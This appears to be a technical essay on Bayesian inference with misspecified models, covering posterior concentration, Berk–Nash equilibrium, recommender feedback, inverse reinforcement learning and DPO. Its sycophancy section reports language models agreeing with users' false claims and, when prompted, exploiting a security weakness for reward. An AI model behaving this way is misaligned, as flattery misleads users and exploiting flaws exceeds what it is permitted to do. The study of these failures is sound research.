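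The factor of two comes from a short calculation. Under the true process, the expected value of L_n(θ) is at most one for every θ, so the expected integral of L_n over the hypotheses outside G_n is at most their prior probability. By Markov's inequality, the chance that this integral exceeds exp(−βn/2) is at most α · exp(−βn/2). These chances have a finite sum over all n, so with probability one the integral exceeds that level only finitely often. The integral over all hypotheses, meanwhile, eventually stays above exp(−n · (h(Θ) + ε)) for any positive ε. Dividing one by the other bounds the posterior probability outside G_n by

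exp(−n · (β/2 − h(Θ) − ε))

which goes to zero if β is greater than 2h(Θ).

A prior that is safe for one person may therefore be unsafe for another whose behaviour fits the model less well. When h(Θ) is 0.056, as for the person who meets both gaps equally often, β must exceed 0.112. A worse model needs a prior with an even thinner tail. Since h(Θ) depends on the unknown truth, nobody can verify the condition from the prior alone. Shalizi also requires the integral of L_n over G_n to be close to its long-run rate by the time the record has length n, and calls this assumption "frankly annoying" because it is awkward to check.

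Under these conditions, the posterior density π_n(θ) satisfies

(1/n) · log π_n(θ) → −(h(θ) − h(Θ))

so each hypothesis loses density at an exponential rate equal to its excess KL rate. With equal shares of the two gaps, θ = 2.20 has a KL rate of 0.168, which is 0.112 above the minimum. Its log density falls behind that of the minimiser by about 11 for every hundred choices. With one more condition, which ensures that the sets G_n eventually include the best hypotheses in any region, the posterior probability of a region goes to zero whenever its smallest KL rate exceeds h(Θ). Chandra and Bhattacharya (2020), in *High-dimensional Asymptotic Theory of Bayesian Multiple Testing Procedures Under General Dependent Setup*, use this rate to show how quickly false discoveries disappear when the number of hypotheses under test grows with the data.

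Shalizi also states that the squared Hellinger distance between the posterior's forecast of the next observation and the true conditional distribution eventually stays at or below h(Θ). This bound holds on average over time but can fail at individual steps. When gaps of 1 make up 10 per cent of the choices, the KL rate h(Θ) is 0.014, but the squared distance is about 0.076 every time a gap of 1 comes up. The proof compares the distance at a single step with a rate averaged over all steps.

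If the parameter space is compact, growing sets are unnecessary. McGoff and colleagues prove concentration for stationary ergodic data and a broad class of models with hidden states. A hidden state could represent a mood that affects a person's choices but that the observer never sees. The posterior concentrates on the parameter values with the best long-run fit, although the observer may never learn the person's initial hidden state. The posterior probability of an open set containing one of these values cannot shrink exponentially fast, so when several values tie, any selection among them must be slower than exponential.

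### A process that no hypothesis matches

Suppose Anna buys tea in packs of two bags and always finishes an open pack before she considers coffee. When no pack is open, she either has coffee or opens a new pack, with equal probability. Her teas come in runs of even length. Shalizi's main example, the even process, has this structure, with 1s for teas and 0s for coffees.

The process is stationary and ergodic, but no fixed number of past mornings is always enough to predict the next one as well as possible. If the observer remembers only the last ten mornings and all ten were teas, he cannot tell whether a pack is open. Suppose his hypotheses are all Markov chains with finite memory of any length in which every transition has positive probability. The best chain without memory has a KL rate of 0.174. One morning of memory reduces this to 0.144, two mornings to 0.087 and ten to about 0.005.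 Every two further mornings halve the rate, so its infimum, h(Θ), is zero, but no hypothesis attains it.

Because there is no minimiser, the posterior keeps drifting towards chains with longer memories, and the probability of every compact set of hypotheses tends to zero. The sets G_n that Shalizi constructs for this example include chains with memories of up to about 13 mornings after 1,000 observations and 28 after a million. Since h(Θ) is zero, any positive β is enough, but the prior must still give extremely little probability to long memories.

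Averaged over time, the observer's predictions nevertheless become as good as those of someone who knows about the packs. He is still wrong about whether Anna ever drinks a single tea between two coffees. She never does, but each of his hypotheses gives this a positive probability. Shalizi notes that some non-Bayesian methods can answer such questions correctly.

### When one record is not representative

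Ben moves to a town with two bakeries that he likes equally. Whichever he enters first becomes his regular one, and he then goes there on 90 per cent of mornings. Each bakery has an even chance of becoming the regular one. Averaged over both possibilities, he visits each bakery half the time, and the Bradley–Terry model that best fits this overall distribution has a reward difference of zero. But an observer who uses this model and follows him for years will become certain of a difference of 2.20 in favour of his regular bakery. The limit of the posterior therefore depends on which bakery he entered first.

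Ben's process is not ergodic. Any stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones, called its ergodic components, and a single record comes from one of them. Shalizi points out that the theorems still apply if h(θ) stands for the KL rate in that record's component. The KL minimiser then varies from record to record. A longer record of Ben's mornings would not reveal that his regular bakery is a matter of chance, but records of many newcomers would. An observer who pooled one randomly chosen morning from each newcomer would settle on a reward difference of zero.

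Habits can also form gradually. Suppose a person with no initial preference has tea with probability (1 + teas so far)/(2 + mornings so far). Her share of teas settles to a limit with probability one, but that limit is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and one. In half of all records, it is below 25 or above 75 per cent, and the observer becomes certain of a reward difference of more than 1.10, either in favour of tea or against it.

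For a non-ergodic process, the best single hypothesis for the overall distribution can predict far worse than a mixture of hypotheses. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, consider an observer who treats binary observations from a symmetric Markov chain as independent. Because of the symmetry, the KL minimiser always gives each symbol a probability of ½. As the chance of switching symbols goes to zero, almost every record of length n becomes all 1s or all 0s. In that limit, each of these two records has a true probability of ½, but the KL minimiser gives it a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so the divergence is n − 1 bits.

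For a record of 100 observations, this is 99 bits. A mixture of all the independent models with a uniform prior gives either constant record a probability of 1/101, so its divergence is only 5.7 bits. The divergence is this small because the posterior moves away from ½ as the record grows. After 100 teas in a row, it gives a probability of 99.4 per cent to a tea rate above 95 per cent.

At the other extreme, the chain switches every time, so the two possible records are strict alternations that differ only in which symbol comes first. The KL minimiser is again ½, and its divergence is again 99 bits, but now no independent model fits either record better than ½ does. The mixture does slightly worse, with a divergence of 102 bits. The process is ergodic, so both records have the same long-run frequencies and the posterior does concentrate on ½.

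An ergodic process can look non-ergodic for a very long time. If Anna switches drinks with probability one in a thousand each morning, the posterior eventually concentrates on 50 per cent tea. But 10,000 mornings, more than 27 years, give an estimate of her long-run share of tea only about as precise as ten independent mornings would.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes a fixed policy, which is unrealistic for people who are new to a task and still improving. If the policy eventually settles, the early choices lose their influence on the average log-loss, and the posterior concentrates on the minimiser for the final policy. But later evidence still has to outweigh the early evidence. Suppose someone ends up choosing A over B with probability 0.73, but chose B with that probability for her first 100 choices, before she understood the options.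 After those 100 choices, an observer who compares reward differences of 1 and −1 will have log odds of about 46 in favour of the wrong one, and will need roughly another 100 choices to return to even odds.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, used simulations to measure how much a wrong model of behaviour harms the inference. The demonstrators moved around a 5 × 5 grid that contained one hole and two reward squares, each worth a whole number of points from 0 to 4. This gave 25 possible reward functions, each with a prior probability of 4 per cent. Moves sometimes went sideways by chance. A learning demonstrator started with every Q-value estimate at zero, updated its estimates after each trajectory, and chose its moves by applying the Boltzmann-rational formula to its current estimates.

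When the observer wrongly assumed a fixed policy, the average posterior probability of the true rewards was barely above 4 per cent after 181 trajectories. Assuming that a stationary demonstrator was learning was about as bad. Each result averages 150 runs. An observer who became certain of a randomly chosen reward function in every run would also average 4 per cent, so the average alone does not show whether the observers were unsure or confidently wrong. When the observer correctly assumed that the demonstrator was learning but had the wrong parameter for the learning rule, the average was at least 20 per cent.

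Inference from individual trajectories was worst near the beginning, when the learner differed most from the assumed expert. Giles and Chan see this as a reason to let people practise before researchers start recording, which many experiments already do. But leaving the practice unrecorded loses information, because an observer with the right learning model can sometimes infer more from a learner than from an expert.

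They illustrate this with two actions that each produce an apple or a banana. If both actions give each fruit half the time, an expert has no reason to prefer one action, so its choices carry no information about which fruit it likes. A learner doesn't yet know that the actions are equivalent, so changes in its behaviour can carry this information. If it tries an action, gets an apple and becomes more likely to repeat the action, it probably likes apples.

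Observing a demonstrator who is still learning can even distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping. Giles and Chan tested four such reward functions in an environment with four states and three actions. Over 500 trajectories, the stationary demonstrator gave no information about which function was true. With a rationality coefficient of 5, the posterior from a learning demonstrator converged to the true function. In the grid, learners could be more informative than stationary demonstrators when the coefficient was 2, but less so when it was 10.

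All these demonstrators were simulated, and the observer always knew the rationality coefficient. It is not yet known whether people learn similarly enough for the advantage to carry over. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes the observer knows less. The observer cannot see the agent's policy parameters, so it estimates them repeatedly as they change, then trains a neural network on these estimates to recover the rewards. The method worked on simple motion-planning problems with artificial agents.

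## When beliefs change the behaviour that is observed

An observer that acts on its inferences affects the evidence it sees next. A film service, for example, shows a viewer films it predicts she will like, and can record her reactions only to those films. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the service trains a model on logged interactions, ranks items by predicted score and recommends the top ones. For a passive observer, the weights in the KL rate come from the environment and the person. When the observer acts on its inferences, the weights also depend on its actions, so the KL minimiser can move as the observer learns.

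### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Let x be the learner's action and y the response it observes. The true probability of the response is Q(y | x), and the learner's model gives Q_θ(y | x). If σ(x) is the share of action x in the record so far, the best-fitting parameters minimise

K(θ, σ) = Σ σ(x) · D(Q(·|x)‖Q_θ(·|x)), with the sum over all actions x

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, used this to describe where a learner with a wrong model can come to rest. For a single learner, the shares σ form a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief μ over the parameters that meets two conditions:

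- Every action with a positive share has the highest expected payoff under μ.
- μ gives probability one to the set of KL minimisers for σ.

This is a fixed point. The shares determine the minimisers, the minimisers determine the best actions, and those must be the actions that produced the shares. The name combines Berk's theorem with Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If the players' models are correct and only one distribution matches the data, the two kinds of equilibrium coincide.

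Suppose a film service shows a viewer either a comedy or a drama each evening, then asks which she would rather have watched. It scores a point if her answer matches the film. It assumes she has a fixed taste and says "drama" with probability θ whatever she has just seen. In fact she tires of what she has seen, and says "drama" 75 per cent of the time after a comedy and 25 per cent after a drama. The KL minimiser is the overall share of "drama" answers:

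θ(σ) = 0.75 · σ(comedy) + 0.25 · σ(drama)

If the service shows only comedies, θ is 0.75, so it infers that she prefers dramas and switches. If it shows only dramas, θ is 0.25 and it switches back. The only equilibrium is an even split, with θ at 0.5. The service then expects to succeed half the time but succeeds only a quarter of the time. These probabilities come from an example in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019), which proves that the shares of comedies and dramas converge to one half even though the individual choices never settle.

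Now suppose that each film makes her want more of the same, so the two percentages are swapped. Showing only comedies makes θ equal to 0.25, which justifies showing comedies. Showing only dramas justifies dramas in the same way, so both are equilibria. An even split is a third equilibrium, but it is unstable, and the shares converge to it with probability zero. If the service starts with a uniform prior and shows a comedy whenever it is undecided, it ends up showing only comedies to three-quarters of such viewers and only dramas to the rest. In Bradley–Terry terms, it infers a reward difference of 1.10 in favour of comedy for the first group and in favour of drama for the second, although all the viewers are alike.

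Once the service shows only comedies, its model fits the new answers perfectly. The model is wrong about what she would say after a drama, and the service no longer collects that evidence. The error is easy to find with the viewer who wants a change, because her answers after comedies clearly differ from her answers after dramas.

Acting on a wrong belief can also make the error larger. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, which goes back to Tversky and Kahneman, an instructor praises or criticises a student after each performance. The performances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so feedback has no effect. The instructor overlooks regression to the mean and believes the next performance equals the last one plus an effect of the feedback and noise.

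The best-fitting effects are the average changes after praise and after criticism. If he praised everything above average and criticised the rest, he would infer that criticism raises the next performance by 0.80 and praise lowers it by 0.80. He would then want to criticise some good performances too, even though insincere feedback damages his reputation. If that damage is twice the performance's distance from the average, in equilibrium he criticises everything up to 0.88 standard deviations above average. He now praises only exceptional performances, which are followed by the largest falls, so he infers that praise lowers the next performance by 1.43 and criticism raises it by 0.33. The gap between the two effects grows from 1.60 to 1.76.

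### Convergence and endless cycles

Esponda and Pouzo proved that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. This leaves open whether it converges at all. To find out, Esponda and colleagues followed the shares σ_n of each action among the learner's first n choices. They proved that, with probability one,

∫ [K(θ, σ_n) − K*(σ_n)] dΠ_n(θ) → 0

where K*(σ_n) is the smallest divergence for those shares and Π_n is the posterior. The posterior therefore concentrates on parameters that fit almost as well as the current minimisers, even if the shares never settle.

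The proof follows the same steps as for a passive observer, with the changing K(θ, σ_n) in place of a fixed divergence. It also requires a positive lower bound on the prior probability of near-minimisers that holds for all possible shares, which follows from continuity and compactness. The posterior need not concentrate on the exact minimisers, because the difference in fit between two parameters may shrink towards zero as the shares change.

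Each new choice changes the shares by

σ_{n+1} = σ_n + (1/(n + 1)) · (e_{n+1} − σ_n)

where e_{n+1} is 1 for the action just taken and 0 for the others. The belief depends approximately on σ_n alone, so the next action does too. The shares therefore move towards whichever action is best under the current minimiser, in steps that shrink as the record grows.

In some cases this is enough to prove convergence. The belief converges with probability one if the parameter is a single number between 0 and 1, each set of shares has a unique minimiser (at which K curves upwards), and there are finitely many equilibrium beliefs. This is because a point that follows such a rule along a line cannot cycle. Li and Oikonomou (2024), in *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs*, proved that the shares converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there are only two actions, the learner maximises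 its immediate payoff, and certain coincidences in the fit of its hypotheses do not occur.

With three actions, the learner may cycle for ever. Esponda and colleagues give an abstract example, which rock–paper–scissors can illustrate. A machine copies every move the learner makes, so every round is a draw, but the learner never realises this. It thinks the machine has fixed habits and estimates them from the machine's past moves. A win scores 1, a loss scores −2 and a draw scores 0. After 400 rocks, 100 papers and 200 scissors, the learner is about to switch from rock to paper. It then plays paper for 700 rounds, scissors for 1,400 and rock for 2,800. Each run lasts as long as the whole history before it, because it takes that much new evidence to outweigh the old. Playing the three moves equally often would be an equilibrium, but any small departure from it grows.

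Li and Oikonomou also show that, under a standard kind of complexity-theory assumption, even an approximate equilibrium can be hard to compute when there are three or more actions. They take this as a sign that no simple learning rule will reach one quickly in general.

Random experimentation does not remove the problem. In Thompson sampling, the learner draws a parameter from its posterior and takes the action that would be best if that parameter were true. Dai (2025), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, considers a finite list of parameters and shows that if a parameter fits clearly worse than some alternative whatever the action, its posterior probability shrinks exponentially. Which of the remaining parameters fits best may depend on the action. In Dai's simulations, the most probable parameter did not converge to a single value.

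The learner's actions may also change the situations it faces later. In *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2016), Esponda and Pouzo therefore weight the divergence by the long-run frequencies of states and actions under the learner's own policy. One example is a worker who does not realise that layoffs are more common when jobs are scarce. She mostly looks for work at bad times, so she becomes too pessimistic about finding another job and accepts wages that are too low. Accepting them affects how often she searches, and so what she learns. Ghosh (2025), in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning*, gives an upper bound on how much payoff such a learner loses in the long run.

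### Recommender systems that change their users

The viewer's answers depended on the last film, but recommendations can also make more lasting changes to what people want. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that earlier models of this process assume passive users, who consume whatever the system recommends and are always influenced by it. The paper adds reactive users, who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to keep their innate preferences from drifting. It works out reactive users' expected opinions and utilities under several policies, in the short and long run.

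This resistance could mislead a system that reads every skipped recommendation as dislike. Suppose a user would accept 70 per cent of the comedies offered if she followed her taste, but she deliberately skips one recommendation in four regardless of taste, so she accepts only 52.5 per cent. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model of accepting against skipping gives a reward difference of 0.10, while her taste corresponds to 0.85. If her taste is also drifting, there is no fixed preference for the estimate to approach. The KL minimiser then summarises how she behaved under the system's influence, which may differ from what she wanted at the start.

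### Learning from people whose tastes one misjudges

People often learn about the world from other people's choices. A busy restaurant suggests good food, but only to someone who has some idea of what the other diners like. In such cases, people infer a fact by assuming what others prefer, and each person's choice becomes evidence for the next person.

In *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020) model a population whose members begin with private information and then repeatedly observe the actions of randomly chosen others. Those actions depend on beliefs and on characteristics such as tastes or attitudes to risk. If everyone knows how these characteristics are distributed, everyone eventually learns the truth. But an arbitrarily small error about the distribution can make everyone certain of one particular answer, regardless of the truth.

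A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a gadget's quality is a number between −3 and 3, and in each round a person buys one if her estimate of the quality plus her own taste is above zero. Tastes are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but everyone thinks the mean is −0.05. At some point people have no new private information, and all estimate the quality at 0.5. Then 69 per cent of them buy. Since they slightly underestimate people's taste for gadgets, they conclude that such high sales require a quality of 0.55. Once they all believe that, 71 per cent buy, and they raise their estimate to 0.60. The estimate keeps climbing until it reaches 3.

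Frick and colleagues describe such learning as "decoupled" from the true state. The later purchases reflect only what people already believe, so nothing corrects the estimate towards the gadget's actual quality. But the estimate may climb very slowly. If people weight all rounds so far equally, as they should if they think the quality is fixed, it rises by roughly 0.05 times the logarithm of the number of rounds, or about 0.7 over the first million rounds. A dramatic result about the limit can therefore involve little harm in any realistic period.

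Fresh evidence can prevent the drift. If the true quality is 0.5 and a fifth of the population tests the gadget each round and ignores everyone else, the estimate settles at about 0.74. The remaining error is roughly 0.05 divided by the share of independent testers, and it shrinks in proportion to the misjudgement of tastes. Bohren and Hauser (2021) found that learning is robust to small misspecifications in their framework, and *Strategic Observational Learning* (2022) attributes the difference between this result and that of Frick and colleagues to the absence of decoupling.

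Having fewer possible answers also helps. If the gadget's quality could only be 0 or 1, people with the same wrong idea of tastes would expect 48 per cent of the population to buy at quality 0 and 83 per cent at quality 1. When everyone believes the quality is 0, half the population buys, which is much closer to 48 per cent, so the belief doesn't change. Frick and colleagues likewise conclude that simplifying what people have to learn can make them less vulnerable to misperceptions.

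Some misjudgements are useful. *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (2023) considers people who choose one after another, each with a private signal and a view of all earlier choices, and who misjudge the quality of other people's signals. Those who slightly underrate others' signals rely more on their own, so later people can learn more from their choices. According to the summary in *Learning about informativeness* (2024), with such mild condescension the expected number of people who choose wrongly is finite.

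Mistakes about which choices are visible can harm learning as much as mistakes about tastes. In *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026), people can misread a missing observation as a definite choice by a predecessor. Even arbitrarily small errors can destroy learning in some settings, although any particular setting may still tolerate errors that are small enough.

### Sycophancy as a Berk–Nash equilibrium

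Language models often agree with users who are wrong, which is called sycophancy. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) explains sycophancy as the behaviour of a learner with a misspecified model of what users reward. The learner can agree with a false statement or correct it. The user approves with probability p_S after agreement and p_H after an honest correction. The learner assumes these probabilities are θ and 1 − θ, so it cannot represent a user who likes both responses or neither.

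Let π be the share of agreement in the record. Approval after agreement and disapproval after a correction both count as evidence for a high θ, and the KL minimiser is their combined frequency:

θ* = π · p_S + (1 − π) · (1 − p_H)

The learner agrees if θ* is above one half and corrects the user if it is below. The film service has the same structure, with both probabilities at 0.25 for the viewer who wants a change and at 0.75 for the one who wants more of the same. Other values give four kinds of outcome:

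| p_S | p_H | θ* if it always agrees | θ* if it always corrects | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Corrects |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Agrees |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Either, depending on its history |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Keeps switching |

In the third row, the user approves of corrections much more often than of agreement, yet the learner may agree forever. Occasional experiments may not prevent this. If the learner corrects the user at random 10 per cent of the time, θ* is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55, still above one half. θ* falls below one half only if the learner agrees less than 80 per cent of the time. A learner that estimated the two probabilities separately would find from the same experiments that the user approves of corrections more often. Xu and colleagues conclude that only p_H > ½ > p_S guarantees honesty from the misspecified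 learner, whereas p_H > p_S is enough for one that knows both probabilities.

The fourth case has a Berk–Nash equilibrium, though they describe it as having none, which is true only of equilibria in which the learner always does the same thing. If the learner agrees a quarter of the time, θ* is exactly one half, so this mixture is an equilibrium. As with the viewer who wants a change, the learner keeps switching while the shares of its actions converge to the mixture.

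Xu and colleagues tested the theory on six language models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT series. Simulated users made false claims, such as that the earth is flat, and the model either agreed with the claim or corrected it. The researchers prompted the model to maximise a satisfaction score of 0 or 1 and listed the results of the last ten rounds in the prompt. They ran ten trials of 50 rounds for each of 100 combinations of p_S and p_H, and measured behaviour in the final ten rounds of each trial.

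The results all matched the theory's predictions. The models rarely agreed when only corrections usually earned approval, and nearly always agreed when only agreement did. The results varied widely when both responses usually earned approval, and the models switched responses most often when neither did.

However, a much simpler rule makes similar predictions: repeat a response if it has just earned approval, and otherwise switch. If both responses earn approval 90 per cent of the time, this rule produces the same response throughout the last ten rounds in about four trials in ten, and which response it is depends largely on luck. If both earn approval 20 per cent of the time, the rule switches in four rounds out of five.

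A learner with a correct model could also behave like this. Suppose it estimates the two probabilities separately, starts both estimates at one half and always picks the response with the higher estimate. If agreement earns approval 60 per cent of the time, the learner may never try a correction. If both responses usually fail, a learner that remembers only ten rounds forgets old failures and tries again. Xu and colleagues compare their misspecified learner with one that already knows both probabilities, which does not separate the effect of a wrong model from that of too little exploration.

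They neither measured nor varied the assumption that the two probabilities add up to one. A more direct test would show a model only approvals of agreement, then ask it how the user would react to a correction. If the assumption holds, each approval should lower the model's estimate of how likely the user is to approve of a correction. If the model estimates the two probabilities separately, that estimate should not change.

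A second experiment manipulated beliefs about risk. The models could report a security weakness for 10 points or exploit it, gaining 100 points if undetected and losing 100 if detected. Exploiting it scores more on average than reporting it only if the probability of detection is below 45 per cent. In the theory, the learner considers only a limited range of probabilities, and the KL minimiser is the value in that range closest to the truth. If the true probability is 80 per cent and the range stops at 10 per cent, the learner settles on 10 per cent. It then expects to gain 80 points per attempt, when the true average is a loss of 60.

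The researchers created these beliefs through prompts. Models whose prompt put the risk below 10 per cent nearly always exploited the weakness, even when detection was certain. Those whose prompt put it above 90 per cent almost never did, even when there was no risk. A third prompt told the models to estimate the risk from experience but keep the estimate between 10 and 60 per cent, and they exploited the weakness less often as the risk rose. But the first prompt also told the models that they rarely updated their belief, even after failures, so it effectively instructed them to ignore the evidence. The experiment shows that a prompt can keep a model's behaviour from changing despite contrary results. It would take a different experiment to show whether training gives language models beliefs of this kind, and whether such beliefs cause the deception seen elsewhere.

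## Why the best-fitting preferences can be the wrong ones

Suppose the KL minimiser is unique, the record of the person's choices is long and the observer doesn't influence it. The posterior then concentrates on the parameter value that best predicts those choices, out of the values the behavioural model allows. That value may not describe what she wants, because log-loss measures only how well a parameter predicts choices, and people don't always choose what they want.

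### Preferences as latent variables

A latent variable appears in a model but is never observed. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* contrasts preferences, which are latent, with ordinary regression parameters. If someone fits a straight line to a curved relationship, no slope is correct, and the best-fitting one depends on which part of the curve the data come from. A person's preferences may be definite even if the model of how she chooses is wrong, but fitting that model may not recover them. Fitting only adjusts a variable until the predicted choices match the observed ones, so a variable labelled "utility" may not represent her preferences, which may not even have the form of a utility function.

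Steinhardt's example is a model of drink purchases that leaves out the temperature. Suppose a customer buys a cold drink rather than a hot one on 95 per cent of warm days and 5 per cent of cool days, and half of all days are warm. A Bradley–Terry model with one fixed reward difference matches her overall share of cold drinks, 50 per cent, exactly when that difference is zero, which implies that she is indifferent. In fact she has a clear preference every day, with a reward difference of 2.94 in favour of the cold drink on warm days and the hot drink on cool days.

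Adding a variable that is correlated with the weather can make the inferred preferences less accurate. Suppose the café puts tables outside on 90 per cent of warm days and 10 per cent of cool days, and the observer includes the tables in the model. The customer buys a cold drink on 86 per cent of days with outside tables, so the model infers that the tables raise the reward of a cold drink to 1.82 above that of a hot one. An owner who believed this might put tables out in January to sell more cold drinks. The model would predict that the customer buys a cold drink on 86 per cent of those days, but the true figure would be 5 per cent. Observing purchases for a century instead of a year would not correct the error.

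### Nine days to write a paper

Steinhardt and Evans imagine Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task such as writing a paper. The work takes 1 unit of effort. The day after she does it, she receives a reward of R, less 0.1 for each day she delayed. A rational planner does the work on the first day if R is well above 1, since waiting only lowers the reward, and never does it if R is below 1. Alice does it on the ninth day.

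One observer assumes that Alice plans optimally apart from Boltzmann-rational noise, and infers both R and the rationality coefficient. The code for a version of this example is in the online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, which StampyAI reposts in a collection of texts on AI alignment. There, R has eight equally likely values from 0.5 to 8, and only the lowest is less than the cost of the work. With the priors in the code, the probability that Alice does not care enough to do the task rises quickly:

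| Days Alice has waited | Probability that R is 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 4 | 87% |
| 6 | 97% |
| 8 | 99% |

By the ninth day, this observer gives Alice only a 0.005 probability of doing the work. When she does it, the observer can explain it only as almost random behaviour. Its average estimate of R jumps to about 4.8, close to the initial 4.4, and after a week of being confident and wrong, it knows little more about R than it did at the start.

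Another observer allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which a person multiplies the value of an outcome d days away by 1/(1 + k·d). *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) illustrates this with money. If k = 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the $110 is worth $3.44 to her now and the $100 is worth $3.23. After 30 days, she will change her mind and take the $100.

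Suppose Alice's R is 4.5 and her k is 2. On the first day, working at once is worth −1 + 4.5/3 = 0.50 to her, and working tomorrow is worth −1/3 + 4.4/5 = 0.55, so she plans to work tomorrow. Waiting is also worth more on each of the next seven days. On the ninth day she can't put the work off any longer, and doing it is worth −1 + 3.7/3 = 0.23, so she does it. She cares about the paper throughout but does not foresee that she will keep changing her plans.

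The observer who allows for this never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care. Before the last day, that observer puts the probability that she will do the work at about 0.2. The probability is no higher because she might still be a rational planner who doesn't care, or might discount the future so heavily that she never starts. Once she has done the work, the observer raises the estimate of R and hardly changes the estimate of her noise.

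Seeing more papers would not correct the first observer's estimate. If Alice treated every paper this way, the posterior of the optimal-planning model would concentrate on R = 8, the largest value the prior allows. In the fitted model, Alice's choices are so noisy that she does the work with a probability slightly above one half on each of the first eight days. The model therefore assigns a probability of only 0.002 to the pattern she actually follows every time, but no other parameter value in the prior gives that pattern a higher probability. A wider prior would give an even larger R, so the estimate depends more on the prior's upper limit than on Alice.

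The option a person chooses most often may not be the one she values most. Evans and colleagues describe an agent that has lunch twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. On the café trip, it takes a long detour that avoids passing a doughnut shop. A model that assumes the agent is time-consistent infers that it prefers doughnuts. Their model, which allows for temptation, infers with probability 0.59 that it prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three journeys, 54 per cent also judged that the agent preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. That result is close to both the model's answer and an even split.

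These conclusions depend on the assumption that the undiscounted reward is what the person really wants. This is reasonable for temptation, but it requires deciding which of her conflicting choices reflect her preferences. A model with hyperbolic discounting may also be misspecified. *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task* simulates procrastination with several types of model, including one with exponential discounting, which does not produce reversals like the one with the $100.

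### Ninety-nine dull days

Steinhardt and Evans also describe someone who spends 99 days on boring work in order to reach an important goal on day 100. Suppose an observer compares two hypotheses about her. Under the first, she enjoys dull work and does it with probability 0.99 every day. This hypothesis gives her a probability of 0.01 of doing something else on the last day, so its log-loss over the whole project is

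99 · (−log 0.99) + (−log 0.01) = 0.99 + 4.61 = 5.60

The second hypothesis, which is true, is that she wants the goal. But the model connecting the goal to her daily behaviour is imperfect, and it gives each of her 100 actions a probability of q. Its log-loss is −100 · log q, which exceeds the false hypothesis's 5.60 if q is below about 0.945. With q = 0.94, the log-loss is 6.19, so the false hypothesis gains 0.59 in log-odds on every such project. After ten projects, the odds in its favour are more than 350 to 1.

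A small mistake about timing can have the same effect. Suppose the goal hypothesis is right about what she wants but predicts the final step on day 99, one day off, and assigns probability 0.99 to its predicted action each day. It is then wrong on two days and has a log-loss of 10.2, which is worse than that of the hypothesis that is completely wrong about what she wants.

The false hypothesis predicts badly if the situation changes. For example, if someone offers her a shortcut to the goal on the first day, it gives a 99 per cent probability that she will carry on with the dull work.

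Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour contains more detail than this. For instance, the way a student studies might show that she is preparing for an exam, so an observer who understood her goal would predict her behaviour better every day. They reply that a model of the underlying mechanism does not always predict better. Models that treat text as a simple sequence of words predicted it better than models that build sentences as trees, contrary to what linguists expected. This is only one historical case, so it does not show that models of the mechanism usually predict worse.

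The data may also leave out the informative days. An online service may have months of records of a student reading course notes but none of her exam or the internship that follows. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward function and focusing on getting those right. Here that would mean giving more weight to day 100, but an observer has to know something about her goals to pick out that day.

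### Direct preference optimisation as a KL projection

A similar problem arises when developers train language models on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the second stage, which trains the language model (the policy) on the fitted rewards, includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it was before this training. If π is the new policy, the aim is to maximise

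E_π[r(a)] − κ · D(π‖π_ref)

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy can be any distribution over answers, the best one is proportional to π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/κ).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) turns this formula round. Solving it for the reward gives, apart from a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt,

r_θ(a) = κ · log(π_θ(a)/π_ref(a))

so every policy has an implicit reward function. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and chooses the policy parameters θ that give the observed judgements the highest likelihood. Developers need neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

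A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers, so most reward functions are not the implicit reward of any policy it can represent. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out what DPO does in that case. Let r* be the true reward function, p_r(a, b) the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring a to b under rewards r, and n(a, b) the number of times people compared the two. With unlimited data, DPO chooses the implicit reward r that minimises

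Σ n(a, b) · D(p_{r*}(a, b)‖p_r(a, b))

with the sum over all compared pairs and all prompts. They call this a weighted KL projection of the true rewards onto the set of implicit rewards. DPO does not compute a posterior, but a Bayesian observer with the same likelihood and a unique minimiser would concentrate on the same answer.

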